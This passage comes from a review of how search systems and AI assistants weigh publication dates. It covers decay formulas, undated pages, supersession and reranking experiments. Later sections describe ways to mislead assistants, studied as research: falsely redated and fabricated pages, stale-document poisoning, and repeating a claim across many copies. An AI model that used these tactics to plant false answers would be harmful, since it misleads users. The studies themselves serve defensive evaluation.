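The Gaussian lowers a page's weight less than the exponential does in the first year, but then reduces it almost to zero. A five-year-old page would have to be 32 times as relevant as a new one to outrank it under the exponential, and 33 million times as relevant under the Gaussian. The Gaussian is a Weibull curve with κ = 2, so using it means assuming that facts become more likely to change as they age. Karhade's Wikipedia data suggest the opposite. The curve might suit job advertisements, which nearly all expire within months, but it would give almost no weight to the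 ten-year-old report on Okafor, which is still true.

In *Cognitive Temporal Document Priors* (2013), Peetz and de Rijke compared seven curves, most of them from research on how people forget, and preferred a Weibull curve to the exponential. With the settings they fitted to newspaper articles, a document's weight falls to 0.47 after a month but is still 0.40 after a year and 0.34 after five. Human memory is a questionable guide to whether a fact is true, but a curve with a long, flat tail at least keeps old pages under consideration. A simpler way to do this is to set a minimum weight. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), which deals with assistants' memories of their users, combines a 30-day half-life with a minimum of 0.15.

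Dates can also serve purely as a tie-breaker. For questions about the present, *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* keeps the documents whose wording matches the question almost equally well and puts the newest first. A page's age then counts against it only when a newer page is about as relevant. The paper acknowledges that the newest timestamp identifies the current office-holder only if it is also the date of the fact. The recently edited directory entry would therefore still rank first.

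### Pages without a date

All these formulas need a date, and many pages do not have one that software can find. The crawler described in *iCrawl* (2016) looked in web addresses, page code and text, and could date about 67% of the pages it collected. The figure is old and comes from one crawl, but it suggests that how an assistant treats undated pages can affect a large part of the results.

An assistant can leave an undated page's relevance score unchanged. This is harmless for a question about the melting point of gold, but for the question about the coach, it treats the page as if it were new. It also rewards publishers for removing dates from old pages.

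Another option is to give an undated page the mean weight of the dated ones. If undated pages have the same mix of ages as dated ones, this is the right estimate of how likely they are to be valid. It also adapts to the question, since the mean is close to 1 when the fact hardly ever changes. The system has to average the weights, not the ages. With *r* = 0.5, a new page and a six-year-old page have a mean weight of 0.52, but a page of their average age, three years, has a weight of 0.22.

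*Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), which scores web pages by how suitable they are for AI search, uses a similar rule. It gives a page with no sign of its date 50 out of 100 for freshness. Under either rule, an undated page can do better than one that shows an old date, so publishers still gain by hiding old dates.

A penalty would remove that incentive, and it makes sense if undated pages tend to be older or less carefully maintained. The studies of dead links and changed pages did not measure whether this is true. A penalty would also lower the weight of sound reference pages that never had a date, and of copies that lost theirs through no fault of the author. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared the freshness of sources in AI answers and Google results, and in effect penalised missing dates by multiplying each service's freshness score by the share of its pages that had a date. That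 is a reasonable way to avoid overrating a service based on a few dated pages, but as a ranking rule it would treat undated pages as if they were very old.

Some systems substitute a date when a document has none. For a contest on searching COVID-19 research, *RMITB at TREC COVID 2020* (2020) treated papers with an empty date field as if they had appeared on 1 January 2020. That made them look older than nearly all research on the pandemic, whatever their real dates.

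It is better to narrow down the date first. A page that mentions Berg's appointment must date from 12 November or later, and a page with an archived copy from 2019 must have existed by then, although its text may have changed since. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes an agent that uses clues in the text and a limited number of further searches to estimate when a page's information was valid. If such clues don't narrow down the date, the mean weight is a sensible default for questions about changeable facts. The assistant should then look for a dated source before relying on the page.

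### Decay and supersession

Decay lowers a page's weight every day, whether or not anything has happened, while a supersession rule keeps the page at full weight until the assistant finds a newer claim that replaces it. Under the supersession rule, the report on Okafor would keep a weight of 1 indefinitely, and the weight of the pages on Ruiz would drop once the assistant found the announcement about Berg.

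Supersession avoids lowering a fact's weight just because it is old, but it works only if the replacement is online, the search finds it, and the system recognises that both passages concern the same coaching job at the same club. If the local newspaper has closed and nobody else reported the new coach, the old claim keeps its full weight even though it is wrong.

The two rules work better together. Let *S* be exp(−*rt*), and let *d* be the probability that the search would have found a replacement if there had been one. If it finds none, then

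P(still valid | no newer claim found) = *S* / (*S* + (1 − *S*)(1 − *d*))

For the three-year-old page about a coach, *S* is 0.22. If a search would find 90% of new appointments, failing to find one raises the probability that the page is still right to 0.74. If it would find only half, as it might for a village club, the probability rises to 0.36. The 90% and 50% are invented to show how much a specific search for a replacement can change the estimate. If a page has a low weight because of its age, that is therefore a reason to run this search before discarding it.

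Laws and official rules often state when they take effect, so a system can compare dates directly. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives each clause an interval of validity. The basic time penalty is zero if the date in the question falls inside the interval, and otherwise grows with the distance to the nearer end. This handles the tax threshold correctly on both 3 January and 15 December. It can also handle rules that a newer version replaces only for some people. In one of the paper's examples, students who enrolled before 2021 still follow the old graduation requirements, so the older document is the right one for them.

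The full formula, however, adds a term for the time between the question and the date the document entered the database, so an old clause that is still in force can lose weight. The share of the score that depends on time also seems too high for questions that have nothing to do with time. Nam and colleagues calculate this share with a function that gives 0.5 when the question contains no time cue and rises from there, so time would count for half of the score even in a question about the melting point of gold.

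### Old values that appear again

A supersession rule can fail when an old claim reappears after its replacement. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested this on a memory system, which is software that stores facts for an AI agent and tracks which are current. The test used 130 changes from software projects, each replacing an old value with a new one. After the system read all the old statements and then all the new ones, 98.5% of the agent's answers about the current values were correct.

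Yadav then repeated the old statements to the system word for word, as might happen when an agent reopens an outdated file. The system treated each one as a new update. Accuracy fell to 10.8%, and 88.5% of the answers contained the old value without the new one.

Yadav's remedy was a guard that stops the system from reinstating a value it has already retired. Accuracy with the guard was 97.7%. This is weak evidence that the guard works in general, because Yadav added it after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases, none of which included a real return to an old value. When a project restores an earlier setting, the guard makes the system keep the wrong value.

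Yadav shows that no fixed rule can handle both a repeated outdated value and a real return to an earlier value if it sees only the values and their order. The sequence Ruiz, Berg, Ruiz could mean that a club replaced Ruiz with Berg and a directory then repeated its old entry, or that the club later dismissed Berg and rehired Ruiz. The rule must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. A more capable model would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

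The assistant needs evidence that the coach changed, such as a report that Ruiz has returned to the club. A list that names Ruiz as coach doesn't show that the coach changed, but an assistant that finds one can look for such a report. If there is none, it can keep Berg as the answer or tell the user that the sources conflict. It also has to check who published any report it finds, because anyone can publish a false one.

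Sorting by date performed poorly even before the old statements reappeared. With the newest statements first, the model answered only 50.8% of the 130 questions correctly and attempted just 72. Yadav attributes this to recent statements about other subjects crowding out the relevant one. After the old statements reappeared, accuracy fell to 6.9%.

The experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and ran once. The drop from 98.5% to 10.8% is too large to be chance, but it comes from a test in which every old statement returned. Yadav did not measure how often that happens to agents in practice. It may be common on the web, since sites republish old articles and directories update pages without checking every line.

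### Setting the rate for each question

A system that uses decay needs a different *r* for different questions. *Recency Ranking by Diversification of Result Set* (Styskin, Romanenko et al., 2011) describes a version of this at Yandex, the Russian search engine. The system counted a document as fresh for three days after it was created or updated. A classifier estimated how much each query called for recent results, and that estimate determined the mix of fresh and ordinary results. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) uses simple rules to identify searches for foundational scientific work and give newness less weight in them.

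Fixed decay rates for whole fields are too crude. *ANML* (2026) proposes 0.001 a year for mathematics, 0.01 for established science, 0.1 for fast-moving machine learning research and at least 0.5 for breaking news. At 0.5, a week-old earthquake death toll would keep 99% of its weight.

In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) use the question itself to estimate how often its answer changes. They sort 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". They also mark whether the answer changes at a steady pace. The date of an annual conference changes every year, while the leader of the Olympic medal table may change every few hours during the Games and then not for years.

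A system can turn a class into a decay rate by dividing one by the expected number of years until the answer changes. If "a year", "a few years" and "many years" are set to 1, 3 and 10 years, a three-year-old page gets a weight of 0.05, 0.37 or 0.74 respectively, so an error of one class makes a big difference.

Models often make such errors. Piryani and colleagues tested six open-weight models. The best, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52% of questions and came within one class for 79%. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced the labels, so these figures partly measure agreement between models. When six graduate students checked 240 questions, their majority choice matched the label 76% of the time. Newer models may do better.

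A system can reduce the effect of these errors by asking the model several times and averaging the resulting weights. Piryani and colleagues asked Llama thirteen times per question. If seven of the answers were "a year", four "a few years" and two "never", the average weight of a three-year-old page would be 0.29, compared with 0.05 if the system used only the most common answer.

When an answer changes at an uneven pace, its current rate of change can be misleading. A month after the Olympics, the medal table is no longer changing, but a page from the second day of the Games is still badly out of date. The system has to estimate how many times the answer has changed since the page appeared. The models adjusted poorly to circumstances. For each question with an uneven pace, Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma two descriptions of the situation that called for different classes. With examples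 in the prompt, Gemma classified each one correctly a little under half the time, but got both right for only 15% of questions.

Where records exist, counting past changes is more reliable than using a model's estimate. A club that has changed coach five times in ten years averages about 0.5 changes a year. Wikidata, a public database, lists start and end dates for many such posts. For a new club with no history, the system could start from the average for similar clubs and adjust it as changes accumulate, as Karhade's method does for new subjects. It could also account for known dates, such as elections and the start of a tax year.

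For a question about the past, such as who coached the club in 2023, the system should switch this decay off.

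## Experiments on how dates change the ranking of results

Many assistants let a language model reorder the search results and weigh their dates, rather than using a fixed formula like those above. Two experiments on this seem to contradict each other. In one, models ranked passages higher when they carried newer dates. In the other, models often ranked outdated passages above the current one, although every passage showed its date and the question called for the latest fact.

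### Invented dates on unchanged passages

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. For each of 129 test queries, a keyword search supplied 100 passages, and each model sorted them by relevance. The researchers then put "Published on" and an invented date in front of each passage and had the model sort the list again. The instructions were the same both times and did not mention dates.

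The higher the model had first ranked a passage, the older the invented date it received. The top passage got 1 January 1926, the second got 1 January 1927, and so on up to 1 January 2025 for the last. A model that sorted only by date, newest first, would have reversed the list.

In a separate test, four of the models chose between pairs of passages that human assessors had given the same relevance grade. The researchers then put a 1980 date on the passage the model had chosen and a 2025 date on the other, and asked it to choose again.

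| Model | Top ten became newer by, 2021 queries (years) | Top ten became newer by, 2022 queries (years) | Average move per passage, 2022 queries (ranks) | Choices reversed in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.91 | 4.78 | 5.3 | 25.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2.80 | 2.18 | 2.4 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.05 | 2.79 | 3.7 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 | 1.46 | 2.3 | 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.24 | 2.97 | 3.8 | not tested |
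| GPT-4 | 1.32 | 1.86 | 2.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 1.40 | 2.0 | not tested |

Within each company's range, the larger or more capable models changed their rankings less. But Qwen2.5-7B reversed fewer choices than LLaMA3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters. LLaMA3-8B also reversed fewer choices than LLaMA3-70B when both passages in a pair were highly relevant (23.7% versus 29.6%).

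The largest move by a single passage was 95 ranks, with GPT-3.5-turbo, but the average shifts were much smaller. One rank corresponds to one year in this design, so a complete reversal would have made the top ten 90 years newer. The largest average shift was 4.78 years, about a twentieth of that.

Some of that shift may have nothing to do with dates. Before the second sorting, the list ran from the oldest date to the newest, so any change in the order could only make the top ten newer and the bottom ten older. Models often change a ranking somewhat when they repeat the task on a reordered list, and Fang and colleagues don't report a second sorting without dates, which would show the size of this effect. They describe a "seesaw" in which the top of the list became newer, the bottom became older and the middle hardly changed, but random reshuffling would produce the same pattern.

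The test with pairs is better evidence, because the passages stayed in the same order and only dates were added. It still lacks a control in which both passages get the same date. The newer date always went to the passage the model had rejected, so a reversal counted as a preference for newer text even if the model's choice between two similar passages was just unstable. The 25% figure therefore probably overstates the effect of dates on LLaMA3-8B.

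About two thirds of the passages in the first test also carried dates from before the first website. A model could reasonably discount a passage about smartphones dated 1931, so the test provides little evidence of how it would choose between pages from 2021 and 2024.

The researchers also did not measure whether the new rankings were worse. For a question about the present, it makes sense to choose the newer of two equally good passages, but moving a passage by 95 ranks is hard to justify as a tie-breaker.

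The results do show a weakness that publishers could exploit. Fang and colleagues point out that most updates to web pages are minor edits, such as fixing a typo, that reset the "last updated" date without changing the substance. The league directory that corrected its stadium capacity but still lists Ruiz as coach would benefit from a preference for recent dates, even if its publisher didn't intend that.

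### Outdated passages above the current one

An and colleagues, at Meta and UCLA, built their test from facts that had changed in Wikidata and passages from old revisions of Wikipedia articles. They wrote 3,658 questions in two versions each, for a total of 7,316 queries. One version asks openly for the latest fact, and the other only implies that the latest is wanted. For each query, a reranker must rank 51 timestamped passages, only one of which is right.

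One question is about the footballer Jeredy Hilterman's most recent club. The right answer, Arminia Bielefeld, is in a passage from a July 2025 revision. In a passage from February 2022 he signs for Emmen, in one from March 2022 he has also moved to NAC Breda, and in one from August 2023 he is on loan at Willem II. People find it easy to pick the right passage. For each of 200 questions, three annotators saw the right passage and three of the hardest wrong ones, and their majority choice was correct for 197.

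The rerankers in the test often ranked outdated passages above the right one. The main measure is mean average precision (MAP), which is the average score over all queries. Each query has only one right passage, so its score is 100 divided by that passage's rank, which gives a score of 100 for first place and 50 for second. Sorting the 51 passages at random would give a MAP of about 9.

The best reranker on average, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66.3 on questions that explicitly requested the latest fact and 58.5 on questions that only implied this. A reranker would score roughly 66.3 if it placed the right passage first for half the queries and third for the rest. The drop of nearly eight points matters for assistants because people rarely add "as of today" when they ask who coaches a club.

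An and colleagues also report an "obsolete ratio", the share of a reranker's errors that involve outdated passages rather than irrelevant ones. It was between 84% and 98% for nearly all the rerankers. Whether this shows a preference for old text depends on how many of the wrong passages in the pool were outdated. If 45 of the 50 were, a reranker that made its mistakes at random would have a ratio of 90%, which is within the reported range. If only 25 were, random mistakes would give 50%, and the reported figures would show a real preference.

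The ratio can also rise as a reranker improves. A good reranker stops confusing a player's current club with unrelated facts such as his place of birth, which leaves the harder mistakes between old and new clubs. This may be why Qwen3-Reranker-8B had one of the highest ratios as well as the best overall score. MAP is the better guide to how serious the remaining mistakes are, since the ratio only shows which kind they are.

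An and colleagues suggest that rerankers favour passages rich in matching content because their training mostly rewards relevance to the subject and seldom teaches them to reject relevant but outdated passages. The Hilterman question partly fits this explanation. The two passages from 2022 come from a section headed "Club career" and describe his debut and later moves, while the correct passage is a short introduction that mentions his club in passing. But the passage from August 2023 is a similar introduction, so it differs from the correct one in little besides the club and the date.

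### How both results can be true

A model can respond to a date simply by associating newer with better, without detecting that one fact has replaced another. To detect a replacement, it has to determine that two passages describe the same player's club, that they disagree, and that the later one therefore answers the question. Fang and colleagues kept the text of each passage the same, so only the date could change its ranking. In the test by An and colleagues, the wording also differs, so an older passage can rank above a newer one if it matches the question more closely.

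An and colleagues measured attention, the weights by which a model draws on different parts of its input, at the point where Qwen3-Reranker-8B scores a passage. With its ordinary instruction, 31.7% of the attention to the query and passage fell on the passage's timestamp, which is only a few characters long, yet the reranker still made many mistakes. A better instruction raised the share only to 33.4%, while MAP rose by about 17 points. The gain therefore probably came more from better use of the date than from more attention to it, although attention is a rough guide to what influences a model.

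*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found a similar reliance on labels in memory systems for AI agents. Some tests of these systems mark old facts with words like "deprecated" or "legacy", which signal that the facts should be ignored. Removing such a marker from an earlier test lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval methods by up to 14 points, because they had no other way to detect that a fact had changed.

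Differences between the two ranking experiments could also explain their results. Fang and colleagues tested general chat models from 2023 and 2024 on ordinary search queries, giving them ten passages at a time with dates spread over a century. An and colleagues tested mostly models built for reranking, the smallest with only 33 million parameters. Their questions all require the newest fact, and the dates are those of real revisions, sometimes only weeks apart. A reranker that scores each passage separately also can't compare two dates, unlike a model that processes ten passages at once. These two studies don't show how much each difference contributes. Testing the same models on passages in which text and date vary independently would help.

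Telling a model to prefer recent text does not reliably prevent outdated answers. In Yadav's test on software projects, a reranker given this instruction led to outdated answers for 41.5% of questions, compared with 37.7% for an ordinary reranker. Both rerankers used a small local model, which may have been too weak to follow the instruction well.

### What a general preference for new pages costs

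An and colleagues also tested several remedies, and checked each on a second set of questions, whose answers rarely change. They took these from a standard set of factual questions and gave every question and passage a random timestamp. Because these dates carry no information, a method that relies on them can only make the results worse.

One remedy An and colleagues tested was an adaptation of TempRALM, which adds a time score to each passage's relevance score. They used the adaptation to rerank passages and did not test the original search system. With Qwen3-Reranker-8B, it raised mean average precision (MAP) from 62.4 to 77.8 on changing facts but lowered it from 60.9 to 40.3 on stable facts.

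| Method | Qwen3-Reranker-8B, changing facts | Qwen3-Reranker-8B, stable facts | Llama 3.2 3B, changing facts | Llama 3.2 3B, stable facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 | 15.5 | 28.9 |
| TempRALM, adapted | 77.8 | 40.3 | 20.0 | 26.1 |
| Optimised instruction, best for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 | 22.3 | 28.8 |
| Optimised instruction, best for stable facts | 68.9 | 62.3 | 21.2 | 29.7 |

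TempRALM gains an average of 15.4 points on questions about changing facts and loses an average of 20.6 on questions about stable ones. If points on both sets count equally, it improves the overall score only when more than 57% of questions are about changing facts. The optimised instruction in the third row gains 16.8 points and loses 1.5, so it improves the overall score when more than about 8% of questions are about changing facts.

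MRAG, which matches passages to the time the question asks about, also kept most of the gain, with little loss on stable facts. With the small model, it raised MAP on changing facts from 15.5 to 19.4 and lowered it on stable facts from 28.9 to 28.6. The small model still did poorly at this task with every method the researchers tried.

A larger model read examples of the reranker's mistakes, described what was wrong with the current instruction, and wrote new versions. It also combined pairs of instructions with different strengths. Over ten rounds, the software kept up to four instructions that no other beat on both sets of questions. The instruction that did best on changing facts was to look for the latest data "as of the query's timestamp" and filter out outdated information. An instruction lets the reranker ignore the date when it doesn't matter, unlike a formula that adds the same bonus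 for newness to every question. The instructions were tested on the same kind of questions used to optimise them, so they might do less well on news sites or forums.

The loss on stable facts is also hard to generalize to the web, because the experiment used random timestamps and dates on the web are not random. A newer page on the melting point of gold may be better researched than an older one, or may be a hasty copy of it, so the loss from preferring new pages could be smaller or larger than 20 points.

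In Yadav's test, sorting statements newest first cut outdated answers from 36.1% to 0.8% of questions. But it also replaced relevant statements with recent ones, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.8% because the model left 58 questions unanswered. About 66 of the 72 answers it did give were right. If asked who coaches a club, an assistant that sorted search results this way might read ten articles from this week about other clubs' coaches.

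Karhade illustrates another problem with an invented medical record. Under a single decay rate for all facts, a patient's permanent genetic mutation, recorded 160 days ago, scores 0.084. Blood pressure readings about 100 days old, which are a poor guide to the patient's blood pressure today, score 0.218. The example slightly overstates the effect of uniform decay, because the readings also match the query better and would have ranked above the mutation without it. But decay does increase the ratio of their score to the mutation's from 1.4 to 2.6.

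Some software already uses such general rates. According to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026), the agent program OpenClaw halves an item's recency score every 30 days, and the search database Qdrant lets developers choose the rate and its weight. Developers can tune these settings on past queries, but a sample dominated by news will lead to a much steeper rate than one dominated by science or history.

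*Re3* (2025), a paper on search for time-dependent questions, proposes a narrower use of dates. The system should first match documents to any time the question mentions, and use freshness to choose among versions of similar documents, to avoid "indiscriminate recency bias". Under this approach, the new page on Berg would rank above the old one on Ruiz, but an article about some other coach would get no boost for being published this morning.

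### Matching a rule's dates to the question

Choosing between versions of a law or regulation is especially difficult because an amendment may change one clause and repeat the rest. Nam and colleagues compared several methods for doing this on 12,000 questions about invented Korean laws, university regulations, company policies and terms of service. A language model wrote the questions and documents. They scored each method by nDCG@5, which is 1 if the right documents are at the top of the first five results and falls if they rank lower or are missing.

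| Method | With keyword search | With search by meaning (BGE-M3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.209 | 0.178 |
| Adding the date to the query | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| Removing documents that seem not to be in force | 0.168 | 0.139 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| Removing documents with the help of the correct dates | 0.332 | 0.277 |

Adding the date to the query made the results worse, probably because the search then ranks documents that mention the date higher, and a rule in force since 2021 may not mention 2023. The language model GPT-4o-mini reordered the results using their text and dates and scored 0.195, slightly below plain keyword search.

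Filtering also did worse than plain search, because an error in a date removes the right document altogether. When the software had the correct dates, filtering did best of all. TimelyRAG instead lowers a document's score as its period of validity gets further from the time the query asks about, so a small error in the date moves the document down a few places rather than removing it. This step adds only two or three milliseconds per query.

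The size of the improvement is less certain than the order of the methods. A breakdown by field in the same paper, labelled with the same measure, gives TimelyRAG an average of 0.199 with keyword search, well below the 0.282 in the comparison and below even the comparison's figure for plain search. The invented documents also make dates matter more than they would for most questions on the open web. Nam and colleagues found that the best weight for time was close to 100% for about 85% of the university questions, because the versions were so alike that their wording hardly distinguished them.

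When GPT-5 compared answers written from the two sets of results, it rated those based on TimelyRAG better in 56% to 66% of cases and those based on plain search better in 13% to 15%. The rest were ties.

On historical questions about the company policies, TimelyRAG with keyword search scored 0.157, against 0.186 for plain search, though it gained slightly on every other type of question. One possible cause is that part of its formula penalises documents that entered the database long before the question was asked, which is wrong when someone asks what the rules were in 2015.

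On a set of financial questions that don't depend on time, TimelyRAG's scores matched plain search to the third decimal place because, as the paper explains, its time score was switched off. The researchers set that score's weight by a different method than they used for the regulations. The test shows that TimelyRAG doesn't worsen results when it detects that time is irrelevant, but not how often it would detect this in a mix of questions that do and don't depend on time.

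A reranker can't promote a page that the first search did not find. Nam and colleagues raised TimelyRAG's score with keyword search from 0.265 to 0.282 by giving it 50 candidates instead of 10, and larger pools added almost nothing. But their collection contained families of similar documents, which a search tends to find together. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* reports that in a more varied collection, the newest relevant item was often missing from the results that best matched the query's wording, so the system scored the whole collection for the test. An assistant can't score the whole web. If its first ten results all come from the hundreds of pages that still name Ruiz, it needs a second search, for a change of coach, to find Berg.

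## Experiments on answering from old and new evidence together

Suppose that second search finds the announcement about Berg. The assistant will probably read it alongside several pages that still name Ruiz, and will have to choose between them when it answers.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose wrongly. Their software compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, starting with those of 1 June and 1 July 2024, and found sentences that had changed. A small language model discarded edits that altered only the wording. Other models then turned the old and new versions of each remaining sentence into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. By November 2024 the collection had 96,124 questions. Some of the "outdated" answers may never have been true, because an edit can also correct a mistake.

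The researchers gave each model today's date and the date each passage last changed, and told it to prioritise the most current information. The table compares two sets of three passages. The first set has one passage with the right answer and two on the same subject that don't answer the question. The second set replaces one of those two with an outdated passage. Models could also say they were unsure, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

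| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

A single outdated passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points. Passages that were merely unhelpful had a much smaller effect. Increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama 70B's accuracy by less than half a point.

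The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order differed between models. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B answered 90% of questions correctly when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 7B did better with the current passage last, answering 70% correctly, compared with 42% when it came first. Developers therefore can't assume that putting the newest passage first will help.

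Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep outdated pages out by adding a Gaussian decay to their search engine. The share of questions with an outdated page in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current page fell too, from 87% to 70%.

Recognising an outdated passage did not always stop a model from using it. When Llama 70B identified the old passage as outdated but failed to recognise the new one as current, 36% of its answers were wrong, compared with 4% when it judged both passages correctly.

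The old passages in this test were earlier versions of the same article, so they closely resembled the current ones. Old pages on the web come from many sites and differ more from current pages, which may make the two easier to tell apart.

An outdated page can also override a model's own correct knowledge. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine. They took questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, then asked them again with one outdated document. In the main comparison, 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct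 medical answers, probably under the same instruction. Errors under that instruction partly reflect the model following it, so the 30% and 37% figures are the better guide to an assistant with a neutral prompt.

### Errors after the search has found the right page

In a project called TREK, Hu and colleagues tested newer models on 144 questions with fast-changing answers, taken from three existing collections. With search, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 64.6%. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's own search tool with DuckDuckGo, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 36.1%, below the 48.6% it scored without search.

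To find out where the errors arose, the researchers' software first checked whether the search results for each wrong answer had included the right pages, or others with the same information. If they hadn't, a model judged whether the search queries or the search engine had caused the failure.

For the second check, the software gave the tested model only the right pages and asked the question again. If the model still answered wrongly, it had misread the evidence. If it answered correctly, the software put the other search results back and asked once more. A wrong answer then meant the other pages had distracted the model. The software ran this check even when the original search had missed the right page, so one error could have two causes.

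Of the GPT-5.4 errors examined, 88.9% involved misreading or distraction, and 27.8% involved failing to find the right page. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main problem, although misreading became more common on the harder questions.

These percentages are based on few errors. They and the paper's significance tests are consistent with 18 errors for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 had 43 answers marked wrong, but the researchers excluded those where the reference answer or the grading was faulty, so its true accuracy was probably above 70.1%.

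The result seems to contradict the February 2026 test on BBC news, in which chatbots almost always answered correctly once they had found the right page. Much of the difference comes from the questions. The BBC questions were multiple choice, and a story published that morning has few older versions to compete with it. In TREK, every question has older answers online, and 64 of the 144 come from a collection whose writers kept revising each question until leading models failed. Improving how chatbots read the pages they find would help most with questions like TREK's, while improving their searches would help most with breaking news.

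### Outdated, off-target and false pages

Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a fixed set of pages for each question. Each set had the right pages and up to 20 distractors of four kinds. They illustrate these kinds with a question about the most Grammy wins for Album of the Year, an award that goes to engineers as well as artists.

| Kind of distractor | Date on the page | Claim |
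|---|---|---|
| Outdated | before February 2024 | Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins |
| Off-target | 2026 | Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists |
| Republished | 2026 | Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied |
| Fabricated | 2026 | John Hanes holds the record with six wins |

The first two kinds were real web pages. The researchers' software made the republished pages by putting new dates on old pages, and it made the fabricated pages by copying a correct page and changing a name or number. It gave these altered pages absurd site names, like "totally real news", as a clue that they might be unreliable. In the last setting, the researchers hid all page addresses.

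| Pages the model received | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With republished and fabricated pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same pages, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 6.3 points. The loss grew to 15.3 points when newer off-target pages replaced some of them, to 27.8 when the set also included republished and fabricated pages, and to 36.8 when the addresses were hidden. The number of distractors stayed roughly the same, so the difference came from the kind of distractor. In a separate run on 64 questions, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well with 20 outdated pages as with 5.

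The evidence on off-target pages is weaker than the rest. Off-target pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by nine points more than outdated pages alone did, but they lowered Qwen's by only two more, or three questions out of 144.

All three models coped better with outdated pages than the models in the Wikipedia test had, probably because they are newer and reason before answering. The prompt also helped by telling the models to sort conflicting values by date and choose the latest relevant one, which is a good rule when every wrong page is older than the right one.

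The same rule, to prefer the newest source, fails with republished pages. Wherever possible, the software gave these pages a later date than the correct page, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would choose the old claim. Some of the 27.8-point loss therefore shows what happens when an assistant has this general instruction and a publisher has put a new date on an old article.

A fabricated page is also hard to detect because it reads like the original except for the changed claim, so a model that can't see the page's address has to compare it with the other pages. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could identify the right answer every time, but the researchers accept that some of the others may be ambiguous.

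Up to 10 of the test's 20 distractors were false or falsely dated, far more than most real searches would return. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), annotators examined Google results for 458 queries and attributed a disagreement to misinformation in only five. But the test's forgeries are easier to spot than real ones, because a real forger would choose a more convincing site name. The result with hidden addresses may be closer to what happens when the site name doesn't reveal the forgery.

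### Whether models should rely on dates and site names

Hu and colleagues then swapped labels between pages and left the text unchanged. Swapping timestamps between correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping site names between correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

The researchers conclude that models judge evidence by surface signals rather than content, but when two pages disagree about who holds a record, the content often can't show which is right, and the date and publisher are legitimate evidence. A careful person would also distrust a true claim on a site called "totally real news". The timestamps had a fairly small effect, which suggests that the models often inferred the order of events from the text or had already learned the answer in training.

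Whether someone can exploit this reliance depends on how easy the label is to fake. A well-known site's address is much harder to fake than a date, which is easy to fake, unless the site's domain has lapsed. An assistant therefore has more reason to rely on an established site's name than on a date. The two swaps don't show that models already rely on names more, because the researchers made the swaps in different settings and the fake names were unusually obvious.

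Models also prefer some types of source to others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users.

Preferring the more credible source seems a reasonable default, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Someone who wants to mislead an assistant could therefore publish many copies of a claim instead of faking a newspaper. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences.

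*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ignore the collection date, or date of last crawl, a label that should not matter.

One of their questions was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The models received two versions of his Wikipedia article, one from August 2024 that listed the Columbus Blue Jackets and one from July 2025 that listed the Boston Bruins. Each version showed the date of its last revision, so the right choice was clear. One version also had a collection date of 16 July 2025, the day in the question, and the other had 17 July. The researchers swapped only those two collection dates.

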